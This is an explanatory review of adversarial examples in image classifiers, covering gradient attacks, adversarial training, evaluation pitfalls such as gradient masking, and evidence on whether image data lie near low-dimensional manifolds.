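# The manifold hypothesis and manifold-based regularisation as a basis for robust neural classifiers

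## Background: small perturbations, regularisation and the argument from manifolds

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Good classifiers rarely err on ordinary photographs, but someone can make them fail by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group reported this independently in 2013, and nobody has found a complete remedy.

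One possible explanation for why small perturbations fool neural networks is based on the manifold hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, real data, represented as long lists of numbers, occupy only a thin, curved, low-dimensional part of the space of all such lists. Training examples come only from that part, so a network may classify points on it correctly but misclassify points a tiny distance away. If this explanation is right, training methods that take the shape of the data into account should help. Whether they are found to help depends partly on the geometry of the data and partly on how hard researchers have tried to fool the trained networks.

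### Attacking a classifier

Many experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A classifier gives each point a score for each of ten classes and labels it with the highest-scoring class. The points where two classes tie for the top score form the decision boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the space around it, like a line across a plane.

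The loss measures how wrong a network's prediction is. A common choice for object recognition is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class $y$ (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*). Training uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights to adjust them and lower the average loss over the training images. The same calculation also yields the derivatives with respect to the pixels, which form the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$. For each of the 3,072 pixel values, this gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and the rate at which it would do so. Ordinary training does not use the input gradient, but an attacker can use it to choose pixel changes that raise the loss.

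An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the classifier mislabels it although its true class is the same as before. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write this as two conditions on the perturbation $\delta$ added to an image $x$ whose correct class is $c^*$:

$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

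Here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the size of the perturbation. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, the $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, and the $L_0$ norm is the number of values changed. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in $L_\infty$, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8.

The perturbation budget is a proxy for the requirement that the true class stay the same, and it works only while it is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey.

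A norm and a budget are part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network assigns any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds only if it assigns a particular wrong label. Robustness claims for new defences usually concern white-box, untargeted attacks.

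Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an arithmetic explanation of why such small changes can be enough. Suppose the score is linear, $w^\top x$, with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. Moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs and $\epsilon = 8/255$, this is about $96m$. Changes with random signs would mostly cancel and, for weights of equal magnitude, typically shift the score by about $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$, or $1.7m$. The large shift therefore comes from coordinating tiny changes across thousands of inputs. In one of their tests, a simple linear model distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the error rose to 99%, though the images are nearly black and white and people could still read them easily.

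Their attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, treats the network as if it were linear near $x$ and takes one step of the full permitted size:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

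$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ pulls the point back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. PGD can follow a curved loss surface where FGSM overshoots.

### Adversarial training, and what counts as robust

The most durable defence puts the attack inside the training. Mądry and colleagues pose it as a min-max problem:

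$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. For CIFAR-10, they ran seven PGD steps on each training image before updating the weights. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, against 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

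The choice of attack also matters during training. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with FGSM alone at large perturbation budgets, it fitted the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD.

Robust accuracy is, in principle, the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget succeeds. Researchers cannot search every allowed perturbation, so they report the share of images that survive some attack. This figure is an upper estimate, because a better attack may be found later. The estimates go wrong for defended networks, but there is little to dispute for ordinary ones. Salvatore and colleagues, for example, report an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% robust accuracy.

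An attack can fail because no error lies nearby or because the attack procedure cannot reach one. Huang (2026) separates these two possibilities in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*. In gradient masking, the error exists but the gradient does not lead to it. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which got past such defences by building adversarial examples on a substitute network and transferring them to the target. According to *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), a masked gradient may be close to zero, point the wrong way, or be too noisy to follow.

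Gradient masking can arise by accident. If a network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the class scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images, 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack alone, and 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

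That set, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these replaces the cross-entropy with a loss that does not depend on the overall scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so it is useful where gradients are misleading. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them and by more than thirty for eight. Adversarial training remained effective, with the network from Mądry and colleagues' work reaching 44.04%, three points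 below the published figure.

The problem was known before 2020. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also listed signs of masking, such as a one-step attack that outperforms an iterative one, or an attack that still fails on some images with an unlimited perturbation budget.

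AutoAttack is a minimum standard, and a defence can mask its gradients from AutoAttack too. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a defence that adds random noise to copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack. They then adapted the attack to the defence by replacing the unusual rule for combining predictions with a plain average, averaging the gradient over many random draws, and taking more steps. Robust accuracy under the adapted attack was about 11%.

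*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test of whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defence. The test replaces the network's last layer so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist within the perturbation budget, then runs the original evaluation to see whether it finds one. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the evaluation failed to do so too often. A high robust accuracy for a manifold-based method is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless we know which attack was used to measure it.

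### Regularisers

Many different functions fit the same training images equally well. A regulariser is a penalty, or a change to the training data, that favours some of them over others. In penalty form, training minimises

$$\text{average loss} + \lambda R(f),$$

where $R(f)$ is large for functions one would rather avoid and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights. Adding random noise to the inputs works without an explicit penalty: a function that changes steeply near a training image gives wrong outputs on the noisy copies, so the noise pushes training toward gentler functions.

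How much robustness this gives depends on which perturbations one trains on. Goodfellow and colleagues compared training on random noise with training on FGSM perturbations of the same maximum size, using handwritten digits. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Two networks, each trained with a different kind of random noise, misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, which is no real improvement, while the adversarially trained network misclassified 17.9%. FGSM is a weak attack, so the last figure overstates how robust that network is. Random noise rarely lines up with the gradient, as the arithmetic above suggests.

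### Manifolds, and directions on and off them

A smooth curve drawn on a sheet of paper is a manifold. Close up, any short piece of it looks straight, and one number, the distance travelled along it, gives a position on it. The curve therefore has an intrinsic dimension of one, while the paper, its ambient space, has dimension two. At each point the tangent direction runs along the curve and the normal direction runs perpendicular to it. The codimension is the ambient dimension minus the intrinsic dimension, here one. A wire bent through a room also has one tangent direction at each point, but it has two independent normal directions. CIFAR-10 images have an ambient dimension of 3,072, so if the images of one class lay on a manifold of 20 dimensions, roughly what some estimates suggest, there would be 3,052 independent normal directions at each point.

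In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) use these terms to describe what robustness requires. They model each class as its own manifold and call the union of these the data manifold. They surround it with a tube containing every point within $\epsilon$ of the data. For a curve on a sheet of paper, the tube is a band with the curve running down its middle. A robust classifier must classify every point in the tube correctly, and the tube has the full dimension of the ambient space however low the dimension of the data manifold.

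The difficulty is easy to compute in a flat case. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies a setting that is flat in the same sense, with many more dimensions. Let the data lie on the horizontal axis of the plane, at points $(t, 0)$, blue where $t$ is positive and red where it is negative. The classifier $f(t,s) = t + cs$ labels a point blue when $f$ is positive. On the axis, $s = 0$, so every value of $c$ labels the data perfectly and gives the same loss. But the distance from the blue point $(1,0)$ to the decision boundary is $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$, which depends on $c$. When $c=0$, the distance is 1 and the shortest path to the boundary runs along the axis. When $c=10$, the distance is about 0.1 and the shortest path is within six degrees of the normal direction.

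### The argument

The case for manifold-based regularisation has four steps:

1. Natural data lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension than the input space.
2. Ordinary training constrains a classifier on that manifold and leaves it poorly constrained in the directions that lead away.
3. Adversarial perturbations exploit this freedom.
4. Training that takes the manifold into account can therefore produce robustness.

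*Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) gives the usual motivation for the first step, that almost every point in image space is meaningless noise and only a small subset are valid pictures. It also warns that people in machine learning often abuse the word "manifold". A set can be thin without being smooth, or without having the same dimension throughout.

A 2020 theorem by Anders and colleagues, restated in *How to track your tangent space* (2026), formalises the core of the claim about training. For any smooth manifold of positive codimension, there is a function that is zero everywhere on the manifold and whose gradient in the normal directions can be chosen freely, subject to a mild technical condition. Adding such a function to a classifier's scores changes no prediction on the data but can completely change the input gradient. The coefficient $c$ in the flat example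 is the simplest instance. The theorem establishes that these functions exist but leaves open which of them training finds.

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a geometric explanation of adversarial examples. They picture the data manifold as a horizontal sheet floating in a cube, with clusters of images from two classes scattered over it. In their simulation, the trained classifier's boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, with shallow dimples that passed below one class and above the other, instead of forming vertical walls between the clusters. An attacker can therefore cross the boundary with a short vertical step, which leaves the manifold and produces an off-manifold adversarial example. An on-manifold example would stay on the sheet and still be a plausible image. Goodfellow and colleagues had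 suggested something similar in 2014, when they compared trained classifiers to a Potemkin village that looks sound only where data naturally occur. But their linear argument does not require a manifold, so the geometric explanation has had a competitor from the start.

*Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes a penalty that favours functions smooth over the data manifold, without adversarial training. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) combines manifold regularisation with adversarial training. It uses a generative model of each class in the network's feature space to represent the manifold, and a penalty that increases as perturbed images move away from it. Plain adversarial training is a difficult comparison for all such methods because it works without using the manifold, guarding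 against perturbations in every direction around each training image. A manifold method that only does better than no defence would therefore be weak support for the argument.

"Takes the manifold into account" can also mean opposite things. In the flat example, penalising the whole gradient of $f$ means penalising $1 + c^2$, which drives $c$ to zero. Penalising only change along the data leaves $c$ unconstrained, because the derivative in $t$ is 1 whatever the value of $c$. Training noise can have the same limitation. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) projects the noise onto the tangent space to improve generalisation. On the flat data, such noise would never move a point off the axis, so it would not constrain $c$ either.

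## Do images lie near a low-dimensional manifold?

The argument from manifolds starts with a claim about data alone, which researchers test mainly by estimating a dimension from a finite sample of images. The estimates are low for every image dataset in common use, but the estimation methods have serious, well-documented failures.

### What the hypothesis states

In its strict form, the hypothesis is that a random image $X$ always falls on some manifold $M$,

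$$P(X \in M) = 1,$$

where the dimension $d$ of $M$ is much smaller than the number of pixel values. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, give this statement and add that real samples are unlikely to satisfy it exactly. The noisy form treats each image as a point on $M$ plus a small disturbance, for instance independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. Noise of this kind spreads the data over the full dimension of the space. The noisy form therefore has content only relative to a scale: the data look $d$-dimensional if one ignores differences of about the size of $\sigma$.

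The union form allows several manifolds. A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which is implausible for images, since a handwritten 8 can vary in more ways than a handwritten 1. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, propose that the support of the data, roughly the set of images that can occur, is

$$\operatorname{supp}(P) = \bigsqcup_{\ell=1}^{L} \operatorname{cl}(M_\ell), \qquad \dim M_\ell = d_\ell,$$

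where the square union sign means that the pieces do not touch and $\operatorname{cl}$ adds each piece's edge points. If all the $d_\ell$ are equal, this reduces to the ordinary hypothesis.

The manifold hypothesis is different from the claim that images vary mostly along a few directions, though people sometimes confuse the two. Principal component analysis (PCA) tests the latter by finding the perpendicular directions in which a dataset varies most. For example, in a set of 32 black images, each with one white pixel at a different position along the same row, the position is enough to describe each image. Sliding the dot smoothly along the row traces out a one-dimensional curve, yet PCA of the 32 images finds 31 directions of exactly equal variance. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) notes that the linear dimension can be as large as the ambient dimension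 when the factors of variation are entangled. Conversely, a cloud of points with large variance in three directions and a little in the other 3,069 has three dominant components, but its dimension is 3,072.

### Estimating a dimension from distances

Most estimators use the growth of volume with radius. Doubling the radius of a ball doubles the amount of data inside it if the data lie on a line, quadruples it on a plane, and multiplies it by $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (2025) expresses the local intrinsic dimension at a point $x$ as this growth rate in the limit of small balls:

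$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\partial \log P(\|X - x\| \le r)}{\partial \log r}.$$

Nobody can take that limit with a finite dataset, so estimators use the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, uses only two of them. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, derive it as follows. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let $\mu = r_2/r_1$. The ball that reaches the nearest neighbour has a volume proportional to $r_1^d$, and the shell between the two neighbours has a volume proportional to $r_2^d - r_1^d$. If the density of data is constant nearby, these volumes are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. Their ratio is $\mu^d - 1$, and it exceeds a value $R$ with probability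 $1/(1+R)$. Hence

$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad -\log\big(1 - F(\mu)\big) = d \log \mu,$$

where $F(\mu)$ is the share of points whose ratio is $\mu$ or less. The density has dropped out, and $d$ is the slope of a straight line through the origin.

Suppose a dataset of five points has these ratios, sorted by size:

| $\mu$ | $\log \mu$ | $F$ | $-\log(1-F)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.095 | 0.2 | 0.223 |
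| 1.32 | 0.278 | 0.4 | 0.511 |
| 1.55 | 0.438 | 0.6 | 0.916 |
| 2.30 | 0.833 | 0.8 | 1.609 |
| 3.90 | 1.361 | 1.0 | infinite |

The last row is unusable, but Facco and colleagues discard the tenth of the points with the largest ratios anyway, because these make the fit unstable. The slope of the line fitted to the other rows is the sum of the products of the second and fourth columns, divided by the sum of the squares of the second column. This is $1.905/0.972 = 1.96$, so the points probably come from a surface. TwoNN only needs the data to be flat and evenly spread out to each point's second neighbour. On 2,500 points from a Swiss roll, a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, it estimated a dimension of 2.01.

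A maximum-likelihood estimator, which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel introduced in 2004, extends the idea to $k$ neighbours. With $T_j$ the distance to the $j$-th neighbour, the estimate at one point is

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \log \frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

More neighbours reduce the random error, but the data must then be flat and even over a larger region.

Local PCA instead applies PCA to each point and its $K$ nearest neighbours, counts the directions with substantial variance, and averages the counts over the dataset. Commonly, a direction is counted if its variance exceeds 5% of the largest. If the neighbourhood is nearly flat, the counted directions are the tangent directions. The method depends on that flatness and on a somewhat arbitrary threshold. It also needs enough neighbours, since $K+1$ points span at most $K$ directions.

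### Why too few images give too low a dimension

If 50,000 points, as many as CIFAR-10 has training images, are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, a smaller ball around the centre with a 50,000th of the volume contains one of them on average. Its radius is $50{,}000^{-1/d}$, which is 0.004 in two dimensions, 0.58 in 20 and 0.90 in 100. In high dimensions, the nearest neighbour is therefore most of the way to the edge of the data, and a slightly larger ball reaches past that edge into empty space. The number of points inside then grows more slowly than $r^d$, so the second neighbour is too far away relative to the first, and the estimate of $d$ is too low. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) gives the same explanation. Small distortions matter because the ratios $\mu$ are close to 1. By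 the formula above, their median is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.035 for $d=20$ and 1.007 for $d=100$.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured the error in maximum-likelihood estimates of the dimension of images. They used a generative network, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and fixed all but a chosen number of its inputs, so the dimension of the pictures could not exceed the number of free inputs. For 10,000 generated pictures of one dog breed, the estimates were 6 to 12 with eight free inputs, 16 to 28 with 32, and 20 to 32 with 64. They were no higher with 128.

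The number of inputs is only an upper limit on the true dimension, so some of that shortfall could be real. Their other test sets a lower limit by adding random noise of a known dimension to CIFAR-10 images. With 256 noise dimensions, the estimates were 20 to 28, compared with 13 to 21 for the original images using the same numbers of neighbours. With 2,560 noise dimensions, they were 136 to 197. An estimate in the twenties is therefore compatible with a true dimension in the hundreds. It is harder to reconcile with data that vary by a comparable amount in most of the 3,072 dimensions, because the estimate would then have been well over 100.

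### Estimates for image datasets

Pope and colleagues applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to several standard datasets, with 3 to 20 neighbours:

| Dataset | Values per image | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7–13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9–19 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 3,072 | 11–23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26–43 |

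Other estimators gave very different dimensions for CIFAR-10. TwoNN gave 11, a method based on paths between neighbours gave 7, and a modified maximum-likelihood method gave 96. TwoNN even assigned a higher dimension to MNIST than to CIFAR-100. Pope and colleagues preferred the estimator they chose because the others did badly on images generated from ten free inputs, which is a reasonable but narrow basis for the choice.

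Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared eight estimators of intrinsic dimension, partly on two image collections whose dimension people believe they know. One has 698 pictures of a sculpted face, with two degrees of freedom for the camera position and one for the lighting. The estimates ranged from 3.49 with TwoNN to 25.71 with a version of local PCA that corrects for curvature. For 6,742 images of the digit 1, where earlier work suggests a dimension of 8 to 11, they ranged from 7.92 to 84.66, and the curvature-corrected PCA again gave the highest. This method had been among the best on artificial manifolds. It likely failed on images because they have hundreds or thousands of directions with tiny but nonzero variance, which add up. Without the two PCA methods, the ranges shrink to 3.49–5.86 and 7.92–12.98. These ranges slightly overstate the agreement, because they use earlier published figures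 for DANCo, which often returned values close to the ambient dimension when Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux ran it.

Das, Iosue and Albert (2025) observe in *HomID* that such disagreement means either that the hypothesis is wrong or that the estimators are biased. They tested six estimators on noise-free data from mathematically defined manifolds of known dimension. These manifolds look the same from every point but bend differently in different directions, and the estimators were generally less accurate on them than on spheres and similar standard tests. Differences in contrast between images may be another source of bias. Huang and colleagues generated data of dimension 70 in which points differed in overall amplitude, and a standard method estimated 22.8. Once they divided out the amplitudes, it estimated 71.9. Because estimators can disagree widely even when the data do lie on a manifold, their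 disagreement is poor evidence against the hypothesis, but it does make any single dimension estimate for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet hard to defend.

The estimates are more trustworthy as rankings of simple datasets. Pope and colleagues started with a set of printed characters and applied up to four kinds of transformation, such as rotation and scaling. Each added kind raised the estimate. With three neighbours, it rose from 1.8 with no transformations to 6.1 with all four. They also found that classifiers needed more training images when generated pictures had more free inputs, while enlarging the pictures made almost no difference to the number needed.

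### One manifold or several

Brown and colleagues base their evidence for separate manifolds on a weakness of generative models. Many such models apply a continuous function to random noise from one connected region. The output of such a function is also connected, so the model cannot leave a clean gap between two groups of images. If classes are separate, training one model per class should work better than training one model on all classes with the same total computation.

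Training a separate generative model for each class lowered the FID score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. Splitting the images at random instead raised the scores to 23.7 and 154.7, so the extra parameters of ten models do not explain the gain. On CIFAR-100, however, the per-class models did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having only 500 images per class, and on SVHN the random split did about as well as the split by class. It is also hard to tell with this test whether classes are truly separate or connected by a few rare, ambiguous images. Brown and colleagues accept that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may be connected.

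They then estimated a dimension for each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes on every dataset except SVHN. To check for random error, they repeated the estimates on subsamples of 1,000 images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-100. The spread between classes was much larger than the spread between subsamples, except on SVHN. This is good evidence that the classes do not all share a single dimension. The union form still assumes that each piece has a single dimension, which may also be wrong.

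### Noise and scale

Camera sensors add random noise to every pixel, and that noise has the full dimension of the image space. In *3L-D*, Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026) photographed the same scale models from the same positions under progressively dimmer light. On raw pixels, the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension rose from about 3.1 in good light to between 31 and 36 in the darkest setting. The scenes were identical, so the increase came from noise.

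A more basic objection is that the number of dimensions a dataset has depends on the scale at which it is measured. With unlimited data, neighbouring images would be so close together that their differences were almost entirely noise, and the estimated dimension of any set of photographs would approach the number of pixel values.

Facco and colleagues argue that a dimension is meaningful if it stays constant over a range of scales. They took 50,000 points on a plane, added slight noise in 20 other directions, and ran the TwoNN estimator on random subsets. Points in smaller subsets are farther from their neighbours, so the estimate reflects a larger scale. With about 1,000 points the estimate levelled off at 2, and with more points it rose as the noise became visible. For handwritten 2s it levelled off at 13.4 with 300 to 500 images and was higher for the full set of 1,032. Denti, Doimo and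 colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, obtain a similar effect without discarding data, by comparing the distances to neighbours farther away.

Such a plateau does not always exist. In the expansion that Das and colleagues use, a neighbourhood of radius $r$ has variance of about $r^2/(d+2)$ along each tangent direction, and curvature adds variance proportional to $r^4$ in the normal directions. Noise adds $\sigma^2$ in every direction, whatever the radius. A plateau therefore requires a radius large enough for $r^2/(d+2)$ to exceed $\sigma^2$ and small enough for the $r^4$ term to stay negligible. If the manifold is strongly curved and the data are noisy, there may be no such radius.

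Research has found that image patches of 3 by 3 pixels concentrate near a two-dimensional manifold. But *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) argues that the manifold hypothesis fails for independent variables, and that pixels far apart in an image may be nearly independent. This is a better argument against a fixed small dimension than against low dimension in general. If two independent patches each lie on a two-dimensional manifold, the pair lies on a manifold with four dimensions, still far fewer than the pair's 18 pixel values. The dimension would then grow with the size and complexity of the image but remain a small fraction of the number of pixel values.

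### Estimates inside neural networks

Researchers also apply these estimators to a network's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The estimates usually rise through the early layers and fall later. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that the true dimension cannot rise this way. Nearly all network layers are Lipschitz, meaning that they stretch distances by at most some fixed factor $L$. Every input within $r/L$ of $x$ lands within $r$ of the output for $x$, so the ball of radius $r$ around the output contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius $r/L$ around $x$. The dimension is determined by how fast this probability falls as $r$ shrinks, and it cannot fall faster around the output than around the input, so the dimension cannot increase through such layers. The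 same holds for unions of manifolds, and estimates for single ImageNet classes also rise through the layers.

The theorem does not apply directly to pixel data. But the figures for image datasets came from the same tools, TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood method. If an estimate rises between the pixels and a later layer, at least one of the two values must be wrong. The errors can be large. In four image networks, Huang and colleagues found that two ways of treating one parameter of their estimator gave values 100 to 214 dimensions apart at the layers where the estimates peaked.

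### The version that robustness needs

The argument about adversarial examples requires that, around each image, the data extend only a short distance in most directions compared with the attacker's budget. It does not depend on an exact dimension, a single manifold or an absence of noise. Classes must also be far enough apart. If two images of different classes were within $2\epsilon$ of each other, an attacker could move both to the same point, and no classifier could classify both correctly.

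Ordinary pixel noise does little to undermine this version. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, the noise moves the image by about 2 units along any one direction. An attack that changes every value by 8 moves the image by $8\sqrt{3072}$, or about 443 units, in a single direction. The noise spreads the training data in that direction by only about 1/220 of that distance.

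The published estimates are only indirect evidence about this version of the hypothesis, because they describe the data at a scale coarser than the perturbation budget. They depend on distances between neighbouring images, which are mostly larger than the budget, since two different photographs rarely match to within 8 levels in every pixel value. The exact dimension matters less, because even if CIFAR-10 had dimension 250 instead of 25, more than 2,800 of its 3,072 dimensions would still be normal to the data.

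## Why a classifier can be wrong just off the data

If images barely vary in thousands of directions, robust and fragile classifiers can fit the training data equally well. The manifold argument is therefore incomplete without an explanation of why training tends to produce the fragile ones.

### What gradient descent does with an unused direction

In the flat example, the data lie at points $(t,0)$. If the score is $f(t,s) = at + bs$, with both weights trainable, a $b$ that is large relative to $a$ brings the decision boundary close to the data without affecting accuracy. Gradient descent leaves $b$ at its random initial value, because the derivative of the loss with respect to $(a,b)$ is a multiple of the input $(t,0)$, whose second entry is always zero. Training increases $a$, which shrinks the ratio $b/a$, but only slowly, because once every point has the right label, the loss is nearly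 flat and $a$ grows like the logarithm of the number of steps.

One leftover weight may do little harm, but thousands of them together can bring the decision boundary much closer to the data. Suppose the data lie on a line in 3,072 dimensions, at a distance of $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from the origin, which is the length of an input whose values are all about 1 in size. A standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of $1/3072$, so the 3,071 weights that training cannot change have a combined length of about 1. If training stops when the scores reach 5, the one trained weight is $5/55 \approx 0.09$. The distance from a data point to the boundary is its score divided by the length of the whole weight vector, or about $5/\sqrt{0.09^2+1} \approx 5$. Along the line itself, the nearest place where the class changes is 55 away.

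*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, by Odelia Melamed, Gilad Yehudai and Gal Vardi, extends this reasoning to small neural networks of the form

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(w_i^\top x,\, 0),$$

where $m$ is the number of hidden neurons and the sign of $N(x)$ is the predicted class. The data lie on a linear subspace of dimension $d-\ell$, so there are $\ell$ normal directions. The weights $w_i$ start as random Gaussian vectors with variance $1/d$ per entry, and the output weights $u_i$ stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. Each gradient step adds to $w_i$ some combination of training inputs. These all lie in the subspace, so the part of $w_i$ normal to it never moves.

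A neuron is active at a data point $x_0$ if $w_i^\top x_0$ is positive. The normal part of the input gradient at $x_0$ is the sum of the leftover parts of the $k$ active neurons, each multiplied by its output weight. This is a sum of independent Gaussian vectors, whose length is easy to bound. With probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$,

$$\big\|\text{normal part of } \nabla N(x_0)\big\| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}} .$$

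With 3,052 normal directions out of 3,072 and half the neurons active, the right-hand side is about 0.5.

A steep gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, because the function may flatten out before its sign changes. A second theorem gives a direct construction. For a point $x_0$ with a positive score, the adversarial direction is the sum of the leftover parts of all neurons with negative output weights, minus the sum of those of all neurons with positive ones. A step in this direction raises the input of each negative neuron, whose own leftover part was added, and lowers the input of each positive neuron, whose part was subtracted. The other neurons' parts interfere, but random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the interference is small if $\ell$ is well above $m$. The score falls until its sign flips. The direction does not depend on $x_0$, so it works for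 every point with a positive score, and its reverse works for every point with a negative one.

This second guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. The proof requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which for 3,052 normal directions allows at most eight hidden neurons. If a quarter of the neurons are active and have the helpful sign, the theorem guarantees a perturbation no longer than about 45 times the score, while the data point has a length of about 55. The theorem is more informative about how the perturbation scales with dimension. Training nearly stops once the lowest scores reach about $\log^2 d$, while the length of a typical input grows like $\sqrt{d}$, so in high enough dimensions the perturbation is tiny relative to the input.

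Melamed and colleagues prove that shrinking the leftover weights helps in their setting. Cutting the initial variance from $1/d$ to $1/(2d^2)$ brings the normal gradient below $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.018 for $d = 3072$. Weight decay also works, because it multiplies the leftover parts by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, and the data produce no gradient to offset this. They also trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller initial weights in the first layer moved the boundary further away in the normal directions, but made almost no difference to attacks confined to the 32 dimensions.

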